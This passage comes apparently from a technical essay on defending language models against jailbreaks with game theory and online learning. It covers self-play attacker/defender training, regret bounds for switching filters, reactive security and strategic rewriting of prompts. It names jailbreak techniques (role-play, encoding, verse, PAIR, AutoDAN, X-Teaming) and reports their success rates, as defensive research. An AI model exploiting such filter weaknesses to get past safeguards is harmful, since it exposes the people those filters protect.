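3. A separate classifier judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender earns reward for harmless answers and for refusing only harmful prompts. The attacker earns the opposite reward, and reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

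Their theorem concerns a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only its own. If training reaches one, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe. The proof scores each exchange between −1 and 1 for the defender, with −1 for an unsafe answer and zero or more for a safe one. Suppose some prompt drew an unsafe answer at equilibrium. An attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would always score −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well, so the defender must also score −1 at equilibrium. But the defender could score zero or more by refusing everything, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

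The argument works because refusal is always available and always safe. If only harmful answers count as losses, the value of this game is zero.

The theorem's guarantee applies to a deployed model only if several conditions hold. Liu and colleagues state that they have not proved that training converges to an equilibrium. The reward model determines what counts as safe, so a harmful answer that it wrongly scores as safe still passes. A refusal must also never score below zero. In their reward scheme, this requires the penalty for refusing a harmless prompt to be no larger than the reward for a harmless answer. Training also adds rewards for correct formatting and for keeping the intent of the seed request. Liu and colleagues treat these as restrictions on the two players' strategies, so the guarantee covers only attackers who obey them.

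The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Language models usually draw their answers at random, in which case the same reasoning limits only the average score on each prompt. A model could average zero while answering harmfully half of the time, if its other answers earned full marks. The theorem does not rule out a defender that refuses everything, so Liu and colleagues include harmless seeds and penalise needless refusals.

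The measured results fall well short of the theorem. During training, the defender came to answer its own attacker harmlessly nearly 100% of the time. Liu and colleagues then tested the trained models with outside attack programs. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, training cut the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly refines a prompt, from 21.8% to 10.8%. The rate for AutoDAN, which optimises a prompt's wording, fell from 17.0% to 10.5%, and the rate for X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, fell from 76% to 66%. The theorem assumes a game in which the attacker sends one prompt, so it covers PAIR and AutoDAN but not X-Teaming. The successes of PAIR and AutoDAN after training mean that the model had not reached the equilibrium, or that the classifiers used in training and testing differ on which answers are safe.

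Self-play training still seems useful for building a better fixed filter. Liu and colleagues compared it with training the same model on a fixed collection of attacks. On adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, the self-play model gave harmful answers to 37.2% and the other model to 50.5%, although the self-play model answered slightly fewer harmless prompts that look suspicious (96.9% against 98.8%). The wider range of attacks in self-play may partly explain the drop in harmful answers. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, while no tactic made up more than 30% in self-play.

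### From regret to the value of the game

A defender can get close to the value of the game without ever solving it. On any sequence of prompts, the best single filter loses no more than a weighted average of all the filters' losses, because the smallest of several numbers is never larger than their average. With the equilibrium probabilities as weights, that average is the expected total loss of the equilibrium defence. It is at most $vT$ if every prompt comes from the modelled set of attacks. So the best filter's total, $L^*$, is also at most $vT$. Adding the regret $R_T$ gives a limit on the defender's average loss:

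$$\frac{L}{T} = \frac{L^* + R_T}{T} \le v + \frac{R_T}{T}$$

For Hedge, the last term is at most $\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$. Freund and Schapire proved a version of this result in 1996 and developed it further in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that the argument works for any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The defender needs to know only how each filter would have done on the prompt that arrived, not v, M or the list of possible attacks.

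Suppose a developer has a role-play filter that stops every role-play jailbreak and no encoded ones, and an encoding filter that does the reverse. Running both would cause more false refusals than users will accept, so the developer can run only one at a time. If the role-play filter runs with probability q, role-play jailbreaks succeed with probability 1 − q and encoded ones with probability q. The larger of these is smallest when q is 1/2, so the equilibrium defence chooses between the filters with equal probability for each prompt, and the value of the game is 1/2.

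If attackers make 10,000 attempts and each attempt counts as a round, Hedge's regret is at most $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times \ln 2 / 2}$, or about 59. The table gives the expected number of successful attempts.

| Role-play share of attempts | Equilibrium defence | Best single filter | Hedge, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,059 |
| 80% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,059 |
| 95% | 5,000 | 500 | 559 |
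| 100% | 5,000 | 0 | 59 |

If 80% of the attempts are role-play jailbreaks, Hedge allows at least 2,941 fewer successes than the equilibrium defence. In the worst case, where attackers split their attempts evenly, it allows at most 59 more. The comparison strongly favours updating because the equilibrium defence can't benefit from predictable attackers. However, the table takes the attackers' choices as given, and attackers who watch the defender might change them.

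### When the losses fall

The totals in the table hold for any order of attempts, but Hedge can do much worse than they suggest over part of the game. Suppose the 8,000 role-play jailbreaks all come before the 2,000 encoded ones. With the learning rate that gives the bound of 59, Hedge loses about 30 rounds while it learns to run the role-play filter. By the end of the role-play attempts, the encoding filter has almost no weight left, and 2,000 rounds are too few for it to recover. Practically every encoded jailbreak succeeds, so the defender loses nearly every round in the last fifth of the game. The total loss is about 2,030, which is still within the bound. The equilibrium defence would have stopped about half of the encoded jailbreaks, including about half of the first ten.

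A defender whose average loss approaches the value of the game may never converge to the equilibrium defence. *Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD* (2016) makes this point about Freund and Schapire's result and adds that in games such as rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium may even "repel" the sequence of weights.

However, Freund and Schapire show that if Hedge plays against an opponent who always picks the most damaging attack for the current probabilities, the average of its probabilities over all rounds is close to an equilibrium defence. A developer could therefore simulate the game before release and deploy the average as a fixed defence. In the two-filter example, 10,000 simulated rounds are enough to bring the worst-case loss within 0.006 of the game's value. Used this way, no-regret learning computes an approximate equilibrium. The resulting defence has the same limitation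 as any other equilibrium defence, because the simulation must include the attacks that will later arrive.

### An attack that both filters miss

Suppose attackers discover that requests written in verse get past both the role-play filter and the encoding filter. The equilibrium guarantee no longer applies, because the developer calculated it for only two attacks and verse is a third. Recalculating it doesn't help, because verse defeats every mixture of the two filters, so the value of the enlarged game is 1.

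The updating defender has zero regret on the verse attempts, although every one of them succeeds. Both filters lose 1 in each of these rounds, so the best filter in hindsight does no better than the defender. Hedge also multiplies both weights by the same factor, so its probabilities stay the same however many successes the developer observes.

Only a new filter can stop these attacks, so someone has to notice the verse jailbreaks, build a verse filter and add it to the class. If 500 verse attempts succeed before the filter is ready, those losses do not count as regret when the comparison is limited to the filters that existed at the time. A developer who takes ten times as long would suffer 5,000 losses and still have no regret from that period. Regret therefore does not measure speed of response, which matters a great deal in practice.

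If the comparator class includes the verse filter from the start, the delay counts towards regret, but the defender is then held to the harsh standard of matching a filter that nobody had yet built. In either case, the central question is whether a developer can build a working filter from the examples at hand, which has to be answered by experiment rather than by the theory.

### Regret against a changing filter

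Once the new filter exists, the defender has to start using it quickly. Plain Hedge may be too slow, as it was when the attackers moved from role-play to encoded jailbreaks. For a defender that follows a deterministic vote, an early remedy was the weight floor that Littlestone and Warmuth used against changing tactics. Herbster and Warmuth (1998) developed the approach that became standard in *Tracking the Best Expert*, which includes a method called fixed share.

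Fixed share adds one step to Hedge. After each round, the defender computes the usual new probabilities, here written $q_{t+1}(i)$, and then redistributes a small fraction α of the total equally among all N filters:

$$p_{t+1}(i) = (1-\alpha)\,q_{t+1}(i) + \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

No filter's probability can then fall below α/N, so a filter that has been useless for years can recover quickly.

The comparator changes too. Instead of the best single filter, it is the best sequence of filters that switches at most k times, with the switching times chosen in hindsight. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove that, with suitable values of α and the learning rate, fixed share's total loss exceeds the total loss of that sequence by at most

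$$\sqrt{\frac{T(k+1)}{2}\,\ln\frac{eNT}{k+1}}$$

where e is the base of natural logarithms. In the example with 8,000 role-play attempts followed by 2,000 encoded ones, a sequence with one switch loses nothing. Fixed share then loses at most about 320 rounds in total, compared with about 2,030 for Hedge. Its actual loss in this case is lower still. With α = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.128, it loses about 66 rounds, most of them just after the change of tactics.

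The bound on extra losses rises with the number of switches. With 1,000 filters and a new best filter every month, which means 11 switches in a year, the bound is about 937 extra losses over 10,000 rounds, or 9.4 per 100. Over a million rounds, the rate falls to 1.1 per 100. A developer must also guess T and k to set α and the learning rate.

Herbster and Warmuth's own bounds are much tighter, with extra loss that grows with the number of switches and with logarithms, not with the square root of the number of rounds. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) describes their logarithmic bound as one for "mixable" losses, which include the squared error of a forecaster who may state a probability. A filter, however, must either answer or refuse, so in the worst case its extra loss must grow with the square root of the number of rounds, even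 with no switches.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also prove that, with the same method, the defender's loss over any stretch of up to τ rounds is at most $\sqrt{(\tau/2)\ln(eN\tau)}$ more than that of the best filter for that stretch. With two filters and τ = 1,000, this is about 66. The link between regret and the value of the game applies to each stretch separately, so in the two-filter example the defender's average loss over any 1,000 consecutive attempts is at most 0.566. This is much closer to what the equilibrium defence offers, though it still doesn't limit the loss in each round. For stretches of ten attempts, the bound allows nearly all ten to succeed.

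These bounds assume a fixed set of filters that are all available from the first round. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) adapts fixed share to a set of forecasting rules that changes from round to round, and proves a regret bound for that version. A verse filter built halfway through the year would be a rule that becomes available late.

### Reactive security against the best fixed plan

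In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) applied the same mathematics to a reactive security team, which learns about vulnerabilities only when attackers use them. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, such a team can do almost as well as the best proactive plan, although security experts usually consider reactive security inferior to finding and repairing weaknesses before anyone attacks.

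The model is a graph in which each point is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path through the graph, and the attacker collects a reward at each point on the path. The defender divides a budget B among the edges. If the defender spends $d(e)$ on edge e, crossing it costs the attacker $d(e)/w(e)$, where $w(e)$, the edge's attack surface, measures how hard that step is to defend.

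In each round the defender divides its budget, the attacker sees the division and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which edges the attacker used. The attacker's profit is the reward minus the cost. The attacker always collects the reward, so a good defence in this model makes attacks unprofitable but does not prevent them.

At the start, the reactive defender knows nothing about the graph and spends nothing. When an attack reveals an edge, the defender adds it to a list of known edges. Each further attack across an edge increases that edge's weight by a constant factor, which is larger for edges that are easier to defend. The defender divides the budget in proportion to the weights. With 100 known edges, each with an attack surface of 1, and 1,000 past attacks, the factor is about 1.1. The defender therefore moves money gradually towards the routes attackers use instead of spending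 everything on the latest one.

The main theorem compares this defender with a proactive one that knows the whole graph but must keep one division of the budget throughout. For a graph with $|E|$ edges, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds the average profit against the best such plan by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln|E|}{2T}} + \frac{B\,(\ln|E| + \overline{w^{-1}})}{T}$$

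where $\overline{w^{-1}}$ is the average of $1/w(e)$ over all edges. With 100 edges of attack surface 1 and 1,000 attacks, the attacker gains at most about 5.4% of the budget per attack. The bound holds for any sequence of attacks, rational or not.

The term $\overline{w^{-1}}$ accounts for the defender not knowing the edges beforehand, and it is small. An attacker can surprise the defender with a given edge only once, because the defender can then spend money on it. Barth and colleagues compare the reactive defender with one that runs the same algorithm but knows the whole graph. This informed defender starts by spending $B/|E|$ on each edge and reduces the share of any edge that nobody attacks. Each surprise therefore saves the attacker at most $B/(|E|\,w(e))$, and the savings over all edges add up to at most $B\,\overline{w^{-1}}$.

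In the graph model, seeing an attack is enough to make a defence against it available. This was not true of the verse jailbreak, which succeeded every time and left the weights unchanged. Patching would work similarly to the graph model if developers could build a working filter from the first verse jailbreak they saw.

Barth and colleagues prove a second theorem for attackers who care about return on attack, meaning total reward divided by total cost. Given enough rounds, the attacker's return against the reactive defender is at most 1 + α times the return against the best fixed plan, for any α above zero (α is a tolerance here, not the fraction in fixed share). This can take many rounds, for example about 47,000 attacks when α = 0.1, there are 100 edges, and the edges leading from the starting point have a total attack surface of 1. They also use an attacker who chooses between two edges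 by coin flip to show that no reactive defender can do much better.

A reactive defender can also do far better than a proactive one who misjudges the attacker's aims. Barth and colleagues imagine a system with many equally exposed targets, only one of which is worth anything to the attacker. A proactive defender who doesn't know which one must spread the budget evenly, and with n targets the attacker's return is n times the return against a well-informed plan. The reactive defender finds the valuable target by seeing where the attacks go. Barth and colleagues add that similar results follow from Herbster and Warmuth's work when the proactive defender may change the plan a fixed number of times.

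Their assumptions only partly fit jailbreak patching. The defender must detect attacks and must be able to move its budget without penalty. For a filter, the nearest counterpart to the budget may be the number of false refusals users will tolerate, which a developer can spread over different kinds of suspicious prompt. The attacker's cost in the model would correspond to the hours or attempts a jailbreak requires. But someone who copies a published jailbreak needs almost no time or effort, however long it took to find.

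Barth and colleagues also assume that each extra unit of defence spending raises the attacker's cost by the same amount. They acknowledge that this does not describe individual attacks and patches, where a single patch may fix a vulnerability completely. Their theorem is better evidence for how to distribute a security team's effort over a year than for whether the next patch will work.

### When one success is too many

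The most restrictive assumption in the reactive model is that no single attack is catastrophic. Barth and colleagues concede that a reactive approach is poorly suited to catastrophic attacks, because there is no "next round" in which the defender can use what it has learned. The objection applies to every regret bound, since adding up losses makes sense if the defender can make up for an early failure by doing better later. If a jailbreak gave someone working instructions for a weapon capable of mass killing, no number of later refusals would compensate.

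Giving such a jailbreak a larger loss doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer assigns the maximum loss of 1 to the gravest jailbreaks and 0.001 to ordinary ones. With two filters and 10,000 rounds, the bound still allows an excess loss of 59, which might mean 59 extra grave jailbreaks succeed. If only five of the 10,000 prompts attempt a grave jailbreak, all five could succeed and the excess loss would still be well below 59.

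An equilibrium defence has the same weakness unless the value of the game is zero or extremely small. A defence that lets each attempt through with probability 1/2 will almost certainly fail within ten independent attempts. Even at a value of 0.01, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Liu and colleagues' theorem is more relevant to this kind of harm because its equilibrium has no unsafe answers, but their trained models remain far from that standard.

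Online learning can give a guarantee this strong if, as before, some filter in the class never errs. With 1,000 filters, the halving algorithm may still let through as many as 9 jailbreaks. Instead of following the majority, the defender could block a prompt whenever any remaining filter would block it. The perfect filter is never removed, so no jailbreak gets through. Each time the defender learns that a prompt it blocked was harmless, it can remove at least one filter, so it makes at most 999 false refusals. At c = 0.05, those would count as much as about 50 missed jailbreaks, which may be acceptable for the gravest subjects but too many for ordinary ones. Without a perfect filter in the class, this rule may miss even the first jailbreak attempt.

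## What happens to the guarantee when attackers respond to each patch?

Hedge's regret bound still holds when attackers respond to each patch, but it compares the defender with a fixed filter that no attacker was trying to beat. A fairer benchmark would include the attacks that each fixed filter would have provoked. No defender can guarantee a result close to that benchmark against every attacker. Weaker guarantees are possible if attackers react only to recent filters, or if each attacker has only a few ways to rewrite a prompt, but jailbreakers probably meet neither condition.

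### What ordinary regret leaves out

When attackers adapt, ordinary regret can be misleadingly high or misleadingly low.

If the developer runs only the role-play filter for 10,000 attempts, attackers who notice will send encoded jailbreaks, and all 10,000 will succeed. The encoding filter would have stopped every one, so the developer's regret is 10,000. But if the developer had run only the encoding filter from the start, the attackers would have sent role-play jailbreaks, and those would all have succeeded too. Neither filter could have achieved the benchmark in the regret formula, which is zero successful jailbreaks.

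Regret can also be low when the player is doing badly. Arora and colleagues imagine a player that is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". It finds an action to which the adversary always responds, on the next round, with a loss of 1 for every possible action. By repeating that action, the player keeps its regret almost at zero, because no alternative would have done better on any later round.

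### Policy regret and the impossibility proof

To repair the benchmark, write $\ell_t(i_1,\dots,i_t)$ for the loss in round t of a defender who has used filters $i_1$ to $i_t$ so far. Ordinary regret compares the defender's loss with $\ell_t(I_1,\dots,I_{t-1},i)$, and policy regret compares it with the loss of a defender who used filter i from the start:

$$P_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(I_1,\dots,I_t)\right] - \min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i,\dots,i)$$

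The two measures agree if the attacker is oblivious. If he is adaptive, Arora and colleagues prove that no defender can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof is short. Every defender must start with some filter, so let y be a filter that it installs first with a probability p greater than zero. The attackers then cause the following losses:

1. In round 1, no filter loses anything.
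2. From round 2 on, every filter loses 1 in every round if the defender's first filter was y.
3. If the first filter was not y, no filter ever loses anything.

The defender's expected loss is p(T − 1), or roughly pT. A defender who always used some other filter would have lost nothing, so policy regret is also roughly pT. Ordinary regret is zero because all filters have the same loss within each round.

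The probability p may be small. If a defender draws its first filter uniformly at random from 1,000 candidates, p is 0.001 and the expected loss over 10,000 rounds is only about 10. But the attackers can reverse the rule, so that every filter loses unless the first one was y. The same defender then has an expected loss of about 9,989, while a defender who always used y would lose nothing.

Suppose a developer releases a model with a filter that explains its refusals in detail. Attackers use the explanations to work out a jailbreak that beats every filter in the class. The developer withdraws the filter the next day, but all later attempts still succeed. The developer's ordinary regret is zero, since no other filter would have stopped those attempts. But its policy regret is large, because attackers could not have worked out the jailbreak if the developer had used a filter with uninformative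 refusals from the start.

Attackers can also exploit a particular algorithm. Arora and colleagues consider EXP3, a relative of Hedge for defenders who see only the loss of the filter they used. An attacker who knows the algorithm can run a copy of it and set each filter's loss equal to its current probability, so the filter the defender is most likely to use always has the highest loss. EXP3's probabilities then drift towards equality, and with ten filters the defender loses about 0.1 per round indefinitely. If the defender instead stayed with any one filter, the attacker's copy of EXP3 would give that filter less and less probability, and the defender's loss per round would fall towards zero.

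### Attackers with short memories

The impossibility proof needs attackers who react for ever to a choice that the developer can no longer change. Arora and colleagues get a positive result by limiting the attackers' memory. Attackers have memory m if the loss in each round depends only on the filter in place and the m filters before it. The defender then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
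2. At the start of each block, choose a filter with an ordinary no-regret algorithm and keep it for the whole block.
3. At the end of the block, give the algorithm the average loss over the block, as if the block had been a single round.

If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the defender's policy regret is at most

$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

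The first term arises because the algorithm plays T/τ rounds, each standing for τ real ones. The second term covers the first m rounds of each block, when attackers may still be reacting to the previous filter. After that they react only to the current filter, as they would if the defender had always used it. The last term covers any rounds left over at the end.

Hedge is unsuitable for step 2 because it needs the average loss that every other filter would have had over the block. The defender can't compute these losses from stored prompts, because attackers wrote those prompts in response to the filter in place. EXP3 needs only the defender's own loss, but its regret bound, $\sqrt{7JN\ln N}$, depends on the number of filters, not just its logarithm. The table gives the resulting bound for ten filters, with the best block length for each case.

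| Attackers' memory (rounds) | Block length, T = 1 million | Extra losses per 100 rounds, T = 1 million | Extra losses per 100 rounds, T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 135 | 22 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 628 | 48 | 10 |

With 1,000 filters, a memory of one round and a million rounds, the bound is already 69 per 100.

When an algorithm's ordinary regret grows with $T^{1/2}$, the best block length grows with $T^{1/3}$ and the policy regret with $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, a million rounds give a policy regret of 10,000, compared with an ordinary regret of 1,000. In 2012, Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method existed. Dekel and others proved in 2014 that a defender who sees only its own losses can't improve on the $T^{2/3}$ rate, according to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018).

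The result gives developers one reason to change filters less often, since they can learn how attackers respond to a filter only by leaving it in place long enough to see the response. But it is a poor argument for leaving a known jailbreak unpatched. During a block of rounds in which the filter stays fixed, an attacker who has found a working jailbreak can reuse it in every round. Those losses are consistent with the guarantee only because a fixed filter would have incurred them too. This delay in patching is also deliberate, unlike one caused by slow detection.

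The assumption of a short memory is the larger problem. Jailbreaks stay online after publication, and an attacker can return to an old one whenever a new patch might have made it work again. If something attackers learned from the first filter still helps them a year later, m is as large as T and the bound is useless.

### When lower regret means higher losses

One might expect a defender with low policy regret to have low ordinary regret too, since policy regret seems the stricter measure. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that the two can conflict. In their construction, which they state in terms of gains, the attackers remember the last two filters and cause these losses:

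| Previous two filters | Current filter | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same as each other | Same again | 0.5 |
| Same as each other | Different | 0 |
| Different from each other | Any | 1 |

A defender who keeps one filter for 10,000 rounds loses about 5,000, and no fixed filter could have done better. But this defender's ordinary regret is also about 5,000, because in each round a different filter would apparently have lost nothing. A defender who alternates between two filters loses about 10,000 but has almost no ordinary regret, since every filter does equally badly in every round. In this game, any defender with low regret by one measure has regret proportional to T by the other. A developer who judged its patching by ordinary regret would choose to alternate, which lets through twice as many jailbreaks.

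The attackers in this construction follow a rule that doesn't seem to serve any purpose of their own. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that a self-interested opponent is more realistic, and they show that the conflict disappears if both sides use no-regret algorithms that change their probabilities gradually, as Hedge and EXP3 do. The defender's policy regret is then of order $\sqrt{T}$ for a fixed m, although they define it as if the alternative filter had been in place for only the last m rounds. This result might cover attackers who slowly shift towards whatever has been working, but it would not cover a crowd that copies a newly published jailbreak overnight.

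### Attackers who rewrite prompts to pass the filter

Some attackers need no memory of earlier filters, because they can probe the current one and rewrite a prompt until it passes. Researchers study this behaviour under the name strategic classification, usually with loan applicants or spammers as the example. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, describes the standard game, which in terms of prompts runs like this:

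1. Someone arrives with a request, which may be harmful or harmless.
2. The defender announces a filter without having seen the request.
3. The sender rewrites the request to pass the filter, if that is possible and worth the effort.
4. The defender sees the rewritten prompt and learns whether the request was harmful.

Rewriting a request doesn't change whether it is harmful. People with harmless requests rewrite them too, as when a programmer rephrases a question after a false refusal. Most of this research assumes that senders know the filter exactly and choose the best possible response. Podimata notes that real people seldom know that much about the filter, though a search program that can query it thousands of times may come close to knowing it that well.

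Let $r_t(i)$ be the version of the prompt that the sender in round t would submit to filter i. Stackelberg regret compares the defender with the best fixed filter, given that senders would have responded to that filter:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t\big(I_t, r_t(I_t)\big) - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t\big(i, r_t(i)\big)$$

Ordinary regret would test filter i on $r_t(I_t)$, the prompt that the sender wrote for the defender's own filter.

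Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, prove that these two measures can also be incompatible. Their example is a spam filter that scores each email on two features. Senders can shift an email a distance of up to 0.1 without changing what it is. There are four kinds of email: two kinds of spam, which make up 5% and 15% of the total, and two kinds of legitimate email, which make up 5% and 75%. The defender can choose between two filters, here called A and B, with these error rates:

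| | Emails written to pass A | Emails written to pass B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Filter B | 0.05 | 0.25 |

When senders tailor their emails to the filter in use, filter A misjudges 20% of them and filter B misjudges 25%, so A is the better choice. But over 10,000 emails, a defender who always runs A has an ordinary regret of 1,500, because B would have misjudged only 5% of the emails that arrived. A defender who always runs B makes 500 more errors than they would have made with A, yet has no ordinary regret, because A would have misjudged 90% of the emails that arrived.

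Filter B has the lower error rate in both columns, so Hedge would wrongly shift nearly all its weight to B, whichever filter the senders are writing for.

Most of the misleading 90% comes from the largest group of legitimate emails, whose original wording narrowly fails A. Their senders make a small change and get through when A is in place, but they have no reason to change anything under B, so the emails they send under B make A look far too strict. A developer who tests a candidate filter on stored prompts could make the same mistake, because stored prompts give full information only if people would have written the same prompts for a different filter.

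Chen and colleagues recover part of the missing information with an algorithm called Grinder, which assumes that senders can shift an email by at most δ. The original email therefore lies within δ of the version that arrived, and whatever the sender would have submitted to another filter lies within 2δ of that version. If another filter classifies everything within 2δ the same way, the defender knows what loss that filter would have incurred. Grinder's Stackelberg regret grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, apart from factors that depend on how finely the emails divide the set of possible filters.

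### How the number of possible rewrites limits the defender

Strategic senders can completely defeat the halving algorithm, even when the class contains a perfect filter. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023) represent possible rewrites as a network in which each prompt is linked to at most Δ others, and a sender can replace a prompt with one linked to it.

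In the counterexample, a harmless question has Δ alternative phrasings, and the class has Δ filters. Each filter accepts a different one of these phrasings and blocks everything else, including the original question. Any one filter would work well by itself, because the user would see which phrasing it accepts and use that one. But in a majority vote, each phrasing gets only one filter's vote, so the defender blocks them all. The user gets a false refusal, but no filter has made an error, so the defender removes none of them and repeats the mistake every time the question arrives.

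The problem remains if each filter votes based on how senders would respond to it. All the filters then vote to answer the original question, so an attacker who starts from one of the other phrasings can switch to the original wording and get through. One filter would have erred on this attacker, but the defender can't tell which one because it never sees the phrasing he started from.

Ahmadi and colleagues solve the problem by making the vote lenient. The defender answers a prompt if at least a fraction 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining filters would answer it. It learns from its errors as follows:

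- If a jailbreak gets through, the defender removes every filter that would have answered the prompt it saw. By the voting rule, these make up at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the list.
- If a harmless prompt is blocked, its sender had no acceptable rewrite. The prompt and its rewrites are at most Δ + 1 versions, each with the support of less than 1/(Δ + 2) of the filters, so at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the filters would block all of them. The defender removes those filters.

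The perfect filter always stays on the list, and the list shrinks by at least a fraction 1/(Δ + 2) with each error. The defender therefore makes at most (Δ + 2) ln N errors. With 1,000 filters, the limit is 82 errors if each prompt has ten possible rewrites and 704 if it has a hundred.

*Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) points out that trying the filters one at a time still makes at most N − 1 errors here. Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that no deterministic defender can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1 errors, even when the class has only Δ filters. Trying those filters one by one makes at most Δ − 1 errors, so no deterministic method has a better guarantee in that case. This simple way of patching may therefore do no worse than voting when attackers rewrite their prompts.

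If no filter is perfect, the bound becomes $e(\Delta+2)(\ln N + L^*)$, where L* is the number of errors the best filter makes when senders respond to it. In the earlier case of 10,000 prompts with 200 jailbreaks, the best of 1,000 filters makes 80 errors. With ten rewrites per prompt, the bound is about 2,835 errors, far more than the 200 a defender would make by answering everything.

A defender can remove the factor Δ by choosing a filter at random, but only if senders see the chosen filter before they rewrite their requests. If senders know only the probabilities, Ahmadi and colleagues show that any defender's regret can grow in proportion to T. Showing the chosen filter helps because harmless users can then find a version of their request that passes. The result also requires that whoever chooses the next request does so before the filter is drawn.

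The regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$ if the requests are fixed in advance, and of order $T^{3/4}$ if they can depend on the defender's earlier choices. To get these rates, the defender answers every prompt in some randomly chosen rounds, so that nobody has a reason to rewrite their request and the defender can see the originals. With a language model, this would mean deliberately letting through every jailbreak that arrived in those rounds.

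*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to infinite classes of filters, where the Littlestone dimension d again replaces the logarithm of the number of filters. When some filter is perfect and each prompt has at most k rewrites, the achievable number of errors grows with d log k if the defender sees the original request before choosing a filter. It grows with dk, apart from smaller factors, if the defender sees the request only afterwards. Ignoring constants, d = 10 and k = 1,000 give about 100 errors in the first case and 10,000 in the second. The second case is the relevant one for jailbreaks, since attackers don't submit a plain version of their request in advance.

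A language model can reword a prompt in an almost unlimited number of ways, so these bounds seem too weak to be useful for filters that react to exact wording. But in the argument for the lenient vote, rewrites that every filter treats alike count only once. A class of filters that respond only to the content of a request, whatever its wording, could therefore have a small effective Δ, though such filters are hard to build.

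### Repeated security games

Defenders who must divide limited protection among several targets face a similar problem. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender chooses how often to guard each target, and the attacker observes these probabilities before picking the target that suits him best. Los Angeles International Airport has used such a model to schedule patrols. For a language model, the targets might be subjects or jailbreak techniques, and the protection might be the strictness that users will tolerate for each. In the repeated game, attackers with different preferences arrive one after another.

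Without a list of the possible attacker types, the defender can't guarantee low Stackelberg regret. Suppose it guards target A with probability w and target B the rest of the time, and doesn't care about target C. Some attackers choose A unless w is high enough to send them to C, and others choose B unless w is low enough. An adversary who picks the attackers can start with the range of w from 0.4 to 0.6. In each round, the adversary tosses a coin to choose the top or bottom third of the range. The next attacker goes to C only if w is in the chosen third or above it (for the top third) or below it (for the bottom third). The chosen third then becomes the new range.

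Whatever w the defender chooses, it is wrong with probability at least one half, and when it is wrong, the target under attack is unguarded at least 40% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds the defender loses at least 2,000 on average, although some fixed w would have lost nothing. This is the same halving attack as the one on a threshold filter, with attackers' preferences in place of prompt scores.

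This attack fails if the defender knows that every attacker belongs to one of k types and knows each type's preferences. Balcan and others showed in 2015 that Stackelberg regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is possible if the defender learns each attacker's type after the round, and of order $T^{2/3}$ if it learns less. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches $\sqrt{T}$ even when several attackers strike at once, the number of targets each attacks varies, and the defender sees only the total result. Its method writes the payoff of every candidate defence as a combination of the payoffs of a few basic ones, so a single total gives an unbiased estimate for all candidates. The paper also proves that no defender can beat this rate in its model.

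This rate is better than the $T^{2/3}$ for policy regret because the attackers here respond only to the current defence and the defender can calculate each type's response. To get this rate for jailbreaks, the developer would need to know how every type of attacker would react to every filter. An attacker with a new technique is a new type, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Planning against a predictable defender

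An attacker who knows how the defender learns can also plan many rounds ahead. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that this can bring large gains against "mean-based" algorithms such as Hedge and EXP3, which nearly always choose the action with the best record so far.

Their example has two attacks and three defensive actions, here called filters L, M and R. Each cell gives the attacker's payoff first, then the defender's. In the original, the 0.1 is instead a number that shrinks as the game gets longer.

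| | Filter L | Filter M | Filter R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Attack 2 | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose first that the attacker commits to a fixed mixture of attacks and the defender plays its best reply. If the attacker uses attack 2 more than half the time, the defender chooses M and the attacker loses 2 per round. If the attacker uses it half the time or less, no filter gives him more than 0 on average. The most he can get by committing, called the Stackelberg value, is therefore 0. The attacker moves first in this game, unlike in strategic classification, where the defender does.

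Against a mean-based defender he can do better by using attack 1 for 5,000 rounds and attack 2 for the next 5,000. The defender's total payoff from each filter, had it always used that filter, develops as follows:

| After round | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | −5,000 | 0 |
| 5,500 | 0 | −4,500 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −4,500 | 0 | 0 |

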